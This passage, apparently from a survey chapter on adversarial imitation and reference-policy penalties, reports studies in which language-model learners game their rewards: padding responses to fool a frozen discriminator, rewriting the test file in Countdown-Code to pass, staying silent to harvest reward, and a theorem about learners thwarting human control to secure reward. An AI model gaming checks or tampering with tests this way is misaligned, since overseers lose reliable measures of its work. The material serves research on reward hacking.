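(The last two rows give the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of lengths, converted to tokens.) The experts' responses averaged 532 tokens. With the frozen discriminator, the learner's responses grew to almost three times that length and scored higher than the experts' in about 92 per cent of pairings. The proxy reward rose while the learner moved away from the experts on length, one of the eight properties the reward was supposed to make it match.

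The discriminator's weights show how this happened. For the adult audience, the frozen discriminator had a weight of 2.57 on length and 2.75 on squared length. These weights add to the log-odds, $\ln\frac{D}{1-D}$, that a response comes from an expert. In units of 2,048 tokens, the mean length rose from 0.280 to 0.723, which adds

$$2.57\,(0.723-0.280)+2.75\,(0.723^2-0.280^2)\approx 1.14+1.22\approx 2.4$$

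This multiplies the odds by more than ten, so length alone would raise the discriminator's probability that a response is the expert's from 50 to about 91 per cent.

That calculation leaves out the interactions between length and other features. The adult discriminator also had weights of −1.78 on helpfulness times length and 2.68 on harmlessness times length, with the ratings scaled to a maximum of 1. For a response rated 8 out of 10 on both, these two terms together add about another 0.3. The interactions between length and topics could raise or lower the result.

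The large weights on length are surprising, because the cloned model's responses were already close to the experts' in length. At the start of the refitted run, the AUC was only 0.52. The two groups differed so little that the fitted weights plausibly reflected, in part, accidents of the sample. Such weights do little harm among responses of ordinary length, where other terms can offset them, but they can badly distort the distance at 1,500 tokens. This may also be why the problem was much weaker when training started from the original model, which differed more clearly from the experts. From that start, the frozen run ended with lengths close to the experts' and an AUC of 0.57 for adults and 0.66 for children.

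#### What happened to quality

Longer responses could in principle have been better ones. To check, Wiliński and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compare each trained model's responses with the original model's on 400 new prompts per audience. It judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs where the verdict changed with the order. The cloned model won 79.0 per cent of the remaining comparisons before any reinforcement learning. The table gives the win rates afterwards:

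| Starting point | Features | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned model | All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Original model | All eight | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Cloned model | Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Original model | Without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Optimising the frozen score lowered the cloned model's performance by about 21 percentage points. This was reward hacking, because the score rose while the responses got worse. In a direct comparison, the model trained on the refitted score beat the one trained on the frozen score 84.2 per cent of the time. When training started from the original model instead of the cloned one, the two were close to even.

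With length removed from the feature map, freezing the distance did almost no harm. This is good evidence that the learner had used length to get its high score, but it doesn't show that designers should leave length out, because length could then drift without affecting the distance. Removing a feature also requires knowing which one to remove, which was easy here because the features had names and visible weights.

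A frozen score can still be useful if the search for high scores is weak. In a separate test, the researchers generated 16 responses per prompt with a larger open model, GPT-OSS-20B, and picked the one that a frozen discriminator scored highest. The chosen response beat a random alternative in 58.2 per cent of the decided comparisons. This gain was modest even though the discriminators separated the model from the experts well, with an AUC of 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children. Picking among 16 ordinary responses gives little chance of finding the extreme ones where the score fails. The models and starting points differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison of weak and strong optimisation.

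PARED learns how to combine the features, but its advantage over a simpler reward is uncertain. When the researchers rewarded the cloned model directly for the average of its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, without a discriminator, its win rate fell to 73.8 per cent. On a second model, Google's Gemma 3-4B, the direct ratings did better, with a win rate of 75.9 per cent against 61.8 per cent for refitted PARED.

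A learner can also raise its win rate while moving further from the experts. In the refitted run that started from the cloned model, judged quality improved while the overall distance between the learner's features and the experts' rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236. So refitting prevented the extreme drift in length but didn't bring the learner closer to the experts.

A language model wrote the study's demonstrations, so the results may not carry over to human experts. One model judged all the responses, and it may be biased towards certain styles and lengths. A bias towards long answers, which is common in such judges, would have helped the frozen run, so it can't easily explain that run's poor result. The reported margins of error cover the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs, and only one pair of runs showed the large length exploit.

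An independent experiment makes a fluke less likely. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, using a discriminator that was itself a language model and read the whole response. In one run, they first trained the learner to copy the teacher's responses, then trained the discriminator on the learner's output and froze the discriminator. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the learner was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, quite unlike the teacher's. When the discriminator trained alongside the learner, they saw no such collapse over thousands of steps. Nobody hand-picked length as a feature in this experiment, so the exploit doesn't depend on that choice.

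### Standing still on a recorded state

A learner can also exploit rewards based on distance to recorded states, even though these rewards have no classifier that could make errors. Under the nearest-state reward, a delivery cart parked at the door gets the maximum reward of zero at every step, the same as a cart that copies the expert's drive perfectly.

Standing still earns more reward than driving as soon as the driving is imperfect. If each move leaves the cart a tenth of a square off the expert's line, the cart loses 0.1 of reward in every state after the first when it drives up the corridor, and none when it waits. The difference is larger early in training, because a cart that tries out moves will often end up in a side bay.

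*Temporal alignment* addresses this by comparing each moment of the learner's run with roughly the same moment of the expert's. Dong and colleagues do this with a simple rule called *segment matching*. It divides the expert's run into as many consecutive segments as the learner's run has steps, then measures each step's distance to the closest state in its own segment. If both runs have the same length, the rule compares step 1 with step 1, step 2 with step 2, and so on. For the corridor, the average distances per step are:

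| Cart's square at each step | Nearest state | Optimal transport | Segment matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (like the expert) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (parked) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 (backwards) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3 (waits once) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Optimal transport already penalises parking, and segment matching also penalises driving backwards. The last row shows the weakness of segment matching, which assumes that the learner should move at the expert's pace. A cart that waits once for a pedestrian is therefore penalised at every later step for being one square behind.

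When learners worked from a fixed dataset of past runs, the flaw in the nearest-state reward made surprisingly little difference. Dong and colleagues used a strong, well-tuned learning algorithm on nine simulated locomotion datasets. Every distance rule they tried had a total score between 752 and 759, with the nearest-state rule at 758, while the true reward gave 796. The most likely reason for the small differences is that the learner can't try parking in one state to see what reward it earns, and such algorithms discourage actions unlike those in the dataset.

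The results were very different when learners had to explore. On nine robot-arm tasks, with two expert runs for each, the nearest-state reward had a success rate of zero on every task. Average success rates across the tasks were 44 per cent for optimal transport, 50 for a version restricted to similar times, and 46 for segment matching, or 49 with smoothed rewards. Dong and colleagues attribute the nearest-state reward's failure to states, such as the initial state, that resemble the expert's but occur at the wrong stage of the task.

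Their conclusion that an exploring learner learns little or nothing from rules that ignore order therefore holds for the nearest-state rule but not for transport. Most of the improvement seems to come from preventing the learner from matching the same recorded state repeatedly, and taking order into account adds a few more points. Even the weaker transport reward did better than the true reward, which reached only 21 per cent because it was too sparse for most learners to find.

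More demonstrations don't necessarily help a reward that ignores the order of states. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of expert runs from 1 to 20 in the fixed-stock tests, performance fell for both nearest-state and plain transport rewards, but not for the time-aware versions. Each extra run adds states that a learner can be close to at the wrong time.

### Rewards that favour long or short runs

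The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, so it favours long runs, and $\log D$ is always negative, so it favours short ones, whatever the discriminator has learned. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows with a three-state example that the positive reward can make a learner prefer a detour over the expert's route.

The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the run ends. The learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and only then to the goal. Suppose the discriminator is perfectly fitted to these two runs:

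| Move | Expert's share | Learner's share | Best $D$ | Reward $-\ln(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

The discriminator correctly gives no reward for the backward move, but going back lets the learner collect the reward for moving from 1 to 2 a second time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's run earns $0.69+0.99\times1.10\approx1.78$, and the detour earns about 2.44. The direct route earns more only if the discount factor is below about 0.73, far lower than researchers normally use.

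The reward $\log D$ is always negative, so it can instead encourage a learner to end its run early. If the discriminator gives a walking robot a score of one half at every step, each step earns a reward of −0.69. Falling over ends the run and stops these penalties, so a robot that can't yet imitate the expert well may do best by falling at once. A third formula, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner from the expert, so most of the learner's rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues found that learners then often ended their runs early too.

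The long responses in PARED came from the learned weights on length, not from this bias. PARED's reward is $\log D$, but each response gets one score regardless of its length, so a longer response doesn't receive more rewards.

The sign of the reward can also make a method look better at imitation than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything, so the reward was the same positive number at every step and contained no information about the expert. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than behavioural cloning did, because the task happens to reward staying upright. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible, the same formula with a trained discriminator failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

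Their remedy is to treat the end of a run as a separate state. After the robot reaches the goal or falls, it stays in this *absorbing state*, and the discriminator learns a reward for being there. If experts finish early, the discriminator rewards the absorbing state, so the robot no longer gains by delaying. If experts keep going, the discriminator treats an early end as unlike expert behaviour. This worked on the robot-arm tasks, and Orsini and colleagues later used the same remedy in their much larger comparison. They found that the best reward formula still depended on who gave the demonstrations. The positive reward worked best with human recordings, and the formula that can take either sign worked best with recordings from trained policies.

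### Irrelevant details in images

A discriminator that works from camera images can use anything in the picture that separates experts from the learner. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms from images with 100 human demonstrations per task. On a task that required lifting a red block, a version of GAIL with shortened training runs scored about 165 out of 200. When the researchers put two extra blocks on the table, its score fell to about 30, while behavioural cloning did about as well as before.

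The discriminator had memorised where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations. The learner's runs began with the blocks elsewhere, so the discriminator could recognise those runs whatever the arm did. Two tests support this explanation. When the researchers started the learner's training runs from block positions in the demonstrations, the learner did much better. When they gave the discriminator 25 new human demonstrations, it classified them as the learner's.

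This problem tends to get worse as the learner improves. At first, a discriminator can tell a clumsy arm from a skilled one by how they move. As their movements become more alike, more of the remaining differences are irrelevant, such as the lighting or the colour of the gripper. Żołna and colleagues retrained their discriminator throughout and still had this problem, so retraining alone doesn't solve it.

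A change to the training removed the advantage the discriminator gained from details that identify a run before the task has begun. Whenever it could distinguish expert runs from the learner's by their first ten frames, when the arm has done almost nothing, training pushed it to stop using the difference. The score with the extra blocks rose to about 180. The method needs examples that differ only in irrelevant ways. The opening frames provide these without extra recording, but they don't show irrelevant differences that appear only later in a run.

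In the block example, the learner couldn't change the detail that distinguished it from the expert, so the reward gave it little guidance on how to lift the block. If a learner can change an irrelevant detail, it can exploit it. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, compare this to a classifier that tells cows from camels by the background. If a camera operator frames shots to satisfy that classifier, the camera may point at scenery with no animal in it. They added a penalty that favours features whose link to the expert label holds across different sources of data. The penalty raised a simulated four-legged robot's average score from 2,163 to 4,291, though results varied widely between runs and were mixed on a simpler navigation task.

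Text discriminators have since shown a similar weakness. Wiliński and colleagues describe work by Damani and colleagues (2026) in which discriminators given whole stories exploited length and made training unstable, while those given summarised features were more stable.

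## What retraining the discriminator repairs and what it leaves

Repeatedly retraining the discriminator tends to remove the reward for a successful exploit. An exploit can score well at first because the discriminator was trained on few examples of it. As the learner uses the exploit more, it makes up more of the sample of learner behaviour, and the next round of retraining teaches the discriminator to associate it with the learner. Its score then falls, and training moves the learner away from it. This works only if the exploit is more common in the learner's behaviour than in the experts' and the discriminator can detect it.

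Excessive length meets both conditions, and refitting did stop the runaway responses that Ye, Chi and colleagues had seen with a frozen discriminator in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. Their comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of refitting, because the two discriminators had different initial training and the researchers chose which saved version of each model to report partly by whether its response length was acceptable. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter learner trained with the refitted discriminator averaged 414 tokens on the main test set, further from the teacher's average of 329 than the 345 it had averaged before training.

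### A test that the learner could rewrite

Cheating is a more serious exploit than length. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, tested whether a refitted discriminator could suppress it. Their method, VARL, combines the discriminator with an automatic check, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. The reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y)=\mathbb{1}[y \text{ passes the check}]\cdot D(\phi(y),x)$$

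where the first factor is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and $\phi$ is the feature map. A response that fails the check earns nothing, however human it looks. This design needs a discriminator score that is never negative. With $\log D$, a passing response would earn less than a failing one, and the learner would do best to fail on purpose.

In the Countdown-Code task, a model has to combine a few numbers to reach a target, such as making 56 from 2, 29 and 54 as 54/2 + 29. It returns two files, its solution and the test program, and is told to leave the test unchanged. During training, the check runs the returned solution against the returned test, so a model can pass by rewriting the test. The researchers measured hacking as the pass rate on the returned test minus the pass rate on the original.

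OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations, 10 per cent of which contained cheating. The learner, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, first learned to imitate them. When the researchers then trained it on the test result alone, its hacking rate ended above 96 per cent, with or without a KL penalty for diverging from the model that imitation had produced. With VARL the rate was 1 per cent, and true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent, nearly as high as in a run that used the original test as its reward. With the discriminator alone, the learner rarely cheated but hardly improved at the puzzles, so the gain in accuracy depended on the test.

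The hacking rate rose briefly around step 30 of the VARL run, then fell back to near zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator classified it as the learner's work. The formula for the best discriminator supports this. If 10 per cent of the demonstrations cheat, its scores are:

| Share of the learner's passing answers that cheat | Score for a cheating answer | Score for an honest answer |
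|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 10 per cent | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 per cent | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 96 per cent | 0.09 | 0.96 |

The top row doesn't fit this explanation well. The demonstrators cheat 10 per cent of the time, so a perfect imitator would too. If the learner cheats less often than that, an ideal discriminator scores cheating higher than honest work, which should push the rate back up. The observed rate is 1 per cent, so something besides closeness to the demonstrations must have lowered it.

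A likely cause is the way the researchers trained the discriminator. Half of the learner's answers in each training batch came from a store of past answers, so the cheating from step 30 stayed in the data after the learner had stopped cheating. They also skipped updates whenever the discriminator was already more than 80 per cent accurate on the newest answers. Both choices could have kept the discriminator penalising signs of the old cheating. But neither reliably removes the demonstrators' faults, and nothing in training would teach the discriminator to penalise a fault that the learner never overuses.

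The learner also did much worse on this task when the researchers added the two factors instead of multiplying them, because a cheating answer then kept its point for passing even after the discriminator had recognised it. Damani and colleagues claim that a learned reward can create pressure against reward hacking when the demonstrations contain the desired behaviour, but they don't claim that their method will always prevent it.

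### Fixes that look right

Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment separates looking like an expert from being correct. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to repair faulty Python programs, using 22,000 from programming competitions, each with a human-written fix. They measured whether the repaired program passed all its tests and how many tokens the fix changed, since people usually repair a program with a small edit.

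- Trained on the test result alone, the model reached high accuracy but rewrote programs from scratch, although its instructions told it not to.
- Trained by cloning or on the discriminator's score alone, it made small, human-like edits but became no better at fixing bugs.
- Trained with VARL, it raised its accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent, and the sizes of its edits closely matched the human ones.

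In one of the paper's examples, a wrong fix looks much like a right one. The faulty program used `^` for powers, which means something else in Python, and stored the result of `.sort()`, which is always `None`. The cloned model corrected the powers but left the sorting line alone, so the program still crashed. The VARL model corrected both, splitting the sorting line in two. Both patches are small and tidy, and a reader would have to know what `.sort()` returns to tell which one works.

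In theory, a discriminator could have learned to tell the human fixes from the learner's. The human fixes were correct and about half of the learner's were not, so a discriminator that could recognise an incorrect fix would have marked it as the learner's, and its score would have worked as a correctness check. Damani and colleagues infer that correctness must have been hard to learn from the demonstrations, since training on the score alone didn't improve accuracy. Retraining the discriminator can't remove a fault it doesn't recognise, even when about half of the learner's output has that fault.

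Adding the tests solves this, but it doesn't give correctness absolute priority, as Damani and colleagues suggest. With the best possible discriminator, the average reward is

$$\alpha\sum_z \frac{\rho(z)\,\pi(z)}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the learner's fixes that pass, and $\pi(z)$ and $\rho(z)$ are how often feature $z$ occurs in the learner's passing fixes and in the experts'. The sum is at most one half, which it reaches when the two match exactly. Suppose that experts make only small edits. A learner that passes 65 per cent of the time but rewrites the whole program in half of its passing fixes averages about 0.22. A learner that passes only 50 per cent of the time and always makes small edits averages 0.25. The reward can therefore favour the less accurate learner. In the bug-fixing experiment this cost didn't appear, since VARL was about as accurate as training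 on the tests alone.

#### Earlier signs of the same problem

Researchers had already seen a gap between style and correctness in models that imitate other models. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined models trained on ChatGPT's responses. Human raters liked their fluent, confident and well-structured answers, but the answers were less factual than ChatGPT's. More imitation data brought the style closer to ChatGPT's but didn't improve answers to factual questions, and sometimes made them worse. Imitating style did have some value, because the models also picked up ChatGPT's avoidance of toxic language.

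*InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) describes a related weakness in discriminators. If GPT-4 writes the demonstrations and a small model writes the comparison responses, the discriminator can tell the two apart by verb choice or formatting. Its score then mostly reflects which model wrote a response, not how good the response is. Sun and van der Schaar expected this problem to get worse as the small model improved. Żołna and colleagues' image discriminators had the same problem in robot-arm tasks, even when they were retrained.

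To fix this, the researchers trained the discriminator to separate the small model's original responses from those it gave after cloning the demonstrations, instead of comparing either with the experts' own. Both sets of responses therefore came from nearly the same model. The researchers then generated several responses from the cloned model and kept the one that scored highest. On a test of helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the chosen responses to the cloned model's ordinary ones 93 per cent of the time. This is encouraging, but the researchers used the score only to select responses, which is a weak form of optimisation. A score built this way also can't reward anything the model failed to learn from cloning.

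### A critic with the expert's answer beside it

A better discriminator might recognise correctness. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained language models to reason using only expert answers, with no automatic check in the reward. Their method, RARO, replaces the classifier with a *critic*, a language model that reads the expert's answer and the learner's side by side, writes out its reasoning about them, then labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. Reinforcement learning trains the same network as both critic and learner.

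Cai and colleagues had first considered a critic that judges one answer at a time. Such a critic becomes uninformative as the learner approaches the expert. When the two are indistinguishable, each of the learner's answers earns 1 or 0 at random, and training reinforces whichever answers happened to earn 1.

The tie option replaces this noise with a steady reward. In their mathematics experiments, the critic earns 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake. It therefore does best to declare a tie unless it is more than 55 per cent sure. The learner earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. If the answers are indistinguishable, the critic always declares a tie and the learner always earns 0.6. In practice, the critic settled at declaring a tie in about 70 per cent of cases.

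The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 models. In this version of Countdown, the model must make 24 from four numbers and has no test file to tamper with. DeepMath is a set of varied maths problems. The poetry figure is how often GPT-5 chose the model's poem over the human original.

| Task and model size | Before training | Cloned | RARO | Rewarded by an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
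| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

On DeepMath, the best rival method without a checker reached 49.3 per cent. Using the trained critic to choose among 16 of the learner's finished answers to each problem, in a knockout tournament, also raised accuracy on DeepMath from about 58 to 68 per cent.

Unlike in the bug-fixing experiment, closeness to the experts improved correctness here, most likely because the critic could detect errors. Cai and colleagues removed the worked solutions from the DeepMath demonstrations, which left mainly final answers, so comparing a learner's answer with the expert's was much like marking it against an answer key. In Countdown, a critic that can do arithmetic can check whether an expression makes 24.

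The critic's written reasoning was essential. When the researchers removed it, the critic declared a tie every time, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 35.9 per cent on DeepMath, compared with 41.3 for the full method and 35.7 for cloning. Damani and colleagues' discriminator, which gave a score without written reasoning or an expert answer for comparison, also failed to teach their version of Countdown. The two studies used different models and data, so the comparison is only suggestive, but both results fit the view that closeness to expert demonstrations can replace a correctness check when the critic can check correctness itself.

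The poetry result is harder to interpret because there is no answer key and a single model judged the poems. That model still chose the human poem three times out of four.

### Copies that a discriminator can't find

Some faults may take too much computation for any practical discriminator to detect. Paul Christiano gives the example of a system that has to draw an original picture. The human demonstrators always draw original ones, but the learner takes an existing picture and modifies it. The learner needs to look at only one picture to do this, while a discriminator may have to compare the result with every existing picture to discover the copying. The discriminator may therefore score the copy as highly as an original drawing.

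Retraining the discriminator helps only if the learner keeps copying the same few pictures, which would then become common in its output. If the learner copies a different picture each time, its output can look as varied as the experts', so the discriminator has no repeated pattern to detect.

A person who judges the drawing directly can also examine how the learner made it. If the system looked up a painting while drawing, the designers can show the judge which one. Christiano points out that this is much harder if the system memorised the painting during training. A discriminator can't use such information, because a record of the learner's internal computation would immediately identify the picture as the learner's. Christiano therefore considers the problem harder for adversarial imitation than for direct judgement, and suggests looking for other ways to train imitators.

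Modern image search weakens the example because it can find near-duplicates quickly, but the argument doesn't depend on pictures. A learner can have information about its own output that an evaluator can't easily recover, such as which obscure essay it paraphrased. Christiano's argument also assumes that the demonstrator is more capable than the learner, so a more capable evaluator doesn't automatically remove the problem.

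### What the feature map leaves out

Designers can focus a discriminator on the differences that matter by choosing its inputs. Damani and colleagues tested this on short stories, using 25,000 human stories from an online forum as demonstrations. For the automatic check, a language model judged whether the learner's story was better than the human one. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, did the final judging.

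When the discriminator was given the full stories, it relied heavily on their length. Retraining it didn't fix this, and the length of the learner's stories swung widely during training. A plausible explanation is that the learner made its stories too long or too short, the discriminator began to penalise that, and the learner then overshot the other way. With a frozen discriminator, the same sensitivity to length had made the stories grow steadily longer.

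The researchers then had another model summarise each story's plot, style and tone, and gave the discriminator only the summaries. Training became steadier, and the learner's win rate against human stories rose from 2 to 22 per cent. Training on the judge's verdict alone produced a slightly higher win rate but much narrower writing. More than half of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of the human ones, and about 30 per cent were overwritten, a fault almost absent under the other methods. The discriminator alone kept the stories close to the human ones in these respects but barely raised the win rate, so a typical mix of tones and genres evidently does little to make a story good.

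A summary that hides length from the discriminator also removes any direct pressure to keep length near the experts'. Damani and colleagues measured similarity to human stories with 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing, which overlap with what the summaries described. Their results are therefore good evidence that the learner matched the kind of property it was trained to match, but weaker evidence about properties missing from both the 15 features and the summaries. In bug fixing and Countdown-Code, the feature map removed the model's written reasoning, so the discriminator put no direct pressure on the reasoning either. Damani and colleagues list the choice of features as a limitation because it strongly affects what the learner imitates.

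### Training that goes in circles

Refitting also keeps changing the reward, a problem that a frozen discriminator doesn't have. Suppose a learner exploits one flaw in the discriminator until a refit corrects it, then switches to another. If the next refits use only recent answers, the discriminator gradually loses the first correction, and the learner can exploit that flaw again.

When Cai and colleagues trained their critic without old examples, its success rate began to swing violently after about 300 steps, apparently because the learner was cycling through tricks the critic had forgotten. The critic eventually labelled everything a tie, and learning stopped. The final model scored 35.4 per cent on DeepMath, no better than cloning. The full method prevented this collapse by drawing half of the critic's examples from a store of all the learner's past answers. Damani and colleagues keep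 a store of past answers for the same purpose.

The discriminator also has to be about as strong as the learner. If it separates the learner's answers from the teacher's too easily, the learner's answers all get similarly low scores and the reward gives little guidance. Ye and colleagues found that both models needed a warm-up before adversarial training. Their 7-billion-parameter learner scored 50.8 in GPT-4o's ratings with the full procedure, 49.7 without its own warm-up and 49.0 without the discriminator's, compared with 49.2 for cloning alone. A larger discriminator lowered the scores slightly. Easy separation at the start is also poor evidence that a discriminator has learned anything useful; *TAD* (2026), which applies a similar method to robots, cautions that its learner may simply begin far from the teacher.

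These techniques reduce the instability without removing it. In Cai and colleagues' poetry experiment, the rewards of both critic and learner kept oscillating. The quality of the poems also oscillated, though it improved overall. Damani and colleagues say they minimised instability through engineering effort but did not eliminate it.

It is also hard to know when to stop an unstable run, because the discriminator's score is relative to the current learner. If the discriminator can no longer distinguish the learner's outputs from the experts', the learner may have matched the experts, or the discriminator may have failed. Cai and colleagues' critic gave frequent ties in its best runs and constant ties in its collapsed ones. They trained their models on closeness to an expert but chose which saved model to keep by its performance on separate validation problems. Ye and colleagues also trained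 on closeness to an expert, and they chose using GPT-4o's ratings together with response length.

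## Closeness to the expert as a limit on another goal

In the methods so far, closeness to the experts was the learner's goal, or at least one factor in its reward. Designers can also reward the learner for something else, such as users' approval or a task score, and use closeness only to restrain it. They choose a *reference policy*, a trusted policy that is often an imitation of humans, and penalise the learner for departing from it. They hope the learner will do better than the humans without doing things no human would do.

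### What the penalty charges

The usual penalty is the KL divergence. With a reference policy $\pi_0$ and a penalty strength $\lambda$, the learner maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big]$$

The second expectation is the KL divergence from the learner to the reference over a whole run, measured in nats. If the reference takes an action with probability $p$ and the learner always takes it, that step adds $\ln(1/p)$ to the divergence. This is 0.7 nats for $p=0.5$, 2.3 for $p=0.1$ and 6.9 for $p=0.001$, so an action that is ten times rarer adds only 2.3 nats more. The divergence is infinite if the learner can take an action that the reference never takes.

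A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for a rare action. For a single decision, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference policy drives a cart over the grass on 1 trip in 1,000, and the proxy reward is 1 point higher for the grass than for the road. The learner then crosses the grass on 0.7 per cent of trips with $\lambda=0.5$, 13 per cent with $\lambda=0.2$, and 96 per cent with $\lambda=0.1$.

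The penalty also gives little protection against the reference's own faults. This may be why a KL penalty failed to stop the cheating in Damani and colleagues' puzzle experiment. If the reference cheated 10 per cent of the time, as its demonstrations did, a learner that always cheated would diverge from it by only about 2.3 nats.

Other measures of closeness can be worse than KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, consider a limit on total variation distance. Moving 1 per cent of the learner's probability to a new action uses 0.01 of that limit, however strange the action is. They prove that, under this limit, the only actions the learner takes more often than the reference does are those that maximise its reward. If the reward-maximising action is disastrous, even a perfect copy of a trustworthy human is therefore a poor reference. A finite KL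 divergence at least prevents the learner from taking actions that have zero probability under the reference.

### When the reference is unsure what a human would do

That protection disappears if the reference is only an imitation, because a learner can be close to a good imitator without being close to the human. Suppose no human would ever dump the cargo, but an imitator trained on the human's recordings dumps it 1 per cent of the time. Behavioural cloning minimises the KL divergence from the human to the imitator, which here is only $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats, so the imitator looks nearly perfect. A learner that always dumps the cargo is 4.6 nats from the imitator but infinitely far from the human.

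Cohen and colleagues argue that this is a serious problem for capable learners. A careful imitator can't be sure what a human would do in a new situation, so it has to give some probability to many actions that no human would take. A learner that seeks reward can then choose whichever of those actions yields the most reward. The imitator should be especially slow to rule out behaviour that is simple to describe, such as maximising a reward.

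Their theorem makes this precise for an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that could be producing the human's actions. The imitator starts by giving each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, then updates the weights on the recordings. Now suppose something happens that has never happened before, an event $E$. The theorem states that some policy can then get as close as desired to the highest possible reward while its KL divergence from the imitator, over the whole remaining lifetime, stays below

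$$K(U)+K(E)+K(c)+d \quad\text{bits}$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes something, $U$ is the learner's goal, and $d$ is a small constant. $c$ combines the target reward with the imitator's probability for the history so far. It is the hardest term to interpret, though changing the target slightly can sometimes simplify it. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

The proof pairs every program that predicts the human with a modified version that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and predicts reward-maximising behaviour afterwards. If the modification adds 20 bits, the modified program starts with at least about a millionth of the original's weight. Recordings made before $E$ can't change that ratio, because both programs predict them equally well. A learner that starts maximising its reward after $E$ therefore incurs a penalty of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats.

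The learner adds this distance only once. The first few actions are strong evidence for the modified programs, so the imitator then predicts more of the same, and continuing adds almost no distance. The learner can also imitate humans faithfully until a suitable event arrives, which leaves all of its permitted distance for later.

The number of demonstrations does not appear in the bound. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to happen, and this effect is very slow. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Reaching a particular time step counts as an event, and some future step numbers, such as $2^{50}$, have very short descriptions.

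This result doesn't translate directly into a practical warning, because the theorem's imitator can't be computed exactly and the learner must be able to find the high-reward policy. There is danger only if near-maximal reward is harmful. The researchers consider it fairly plausible that a learner acting in the real world could secure maximal reward permanently only by thwarting human control and setting its own reward. The theorem is compatible with the argument that pure imitation is safe. An imitator that only samples from its predictions would rarely follow the modified programs, and the danger comes from adding a learner that looks for them.

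#### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The learner played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model played the student and also served as the reference. After each student reply, the learner received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a separate classifier rated the reply. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

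The researchers had trouble with an ordinary penalty because it no longer mattered once the learner found a strategy with a high enough reward, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the learner from getting started. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They trained three learners with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, but discarded one of the four because it had learned to collect much less reward.

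With a limit of 20 nats, the learner found that it could say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns 0.5. The learner also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies and therefore more rewards. It used most of its nats at the start, and staying silent after that took few more. With a limit of 10 nats, the learner used nearly all of them on the same strategy but carried it out less reliably.

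GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference against 20-nat learner | Reference, 88.7% | Reference, 96.0% |
| Reference against 10-nat learner | Reference, 84.7% | Reference, 71.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat learner | 10-nat learner, 82.3% | 10-nat learner, 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats allows a learner to do consistently what the reference model does in about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that a teacher keeps silent after a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 of the conversations in the reference model's training data. If they are right, the learner is further from real people than from the reference model that imitates them.

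Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the total budget the same lowered the average divergence from the reference per token. Silence was about as common as before with the 10-nat budget and more common with the 20-nat budget. A low average divergence per token is therefore weak evidence that a learner behaves like its reference.

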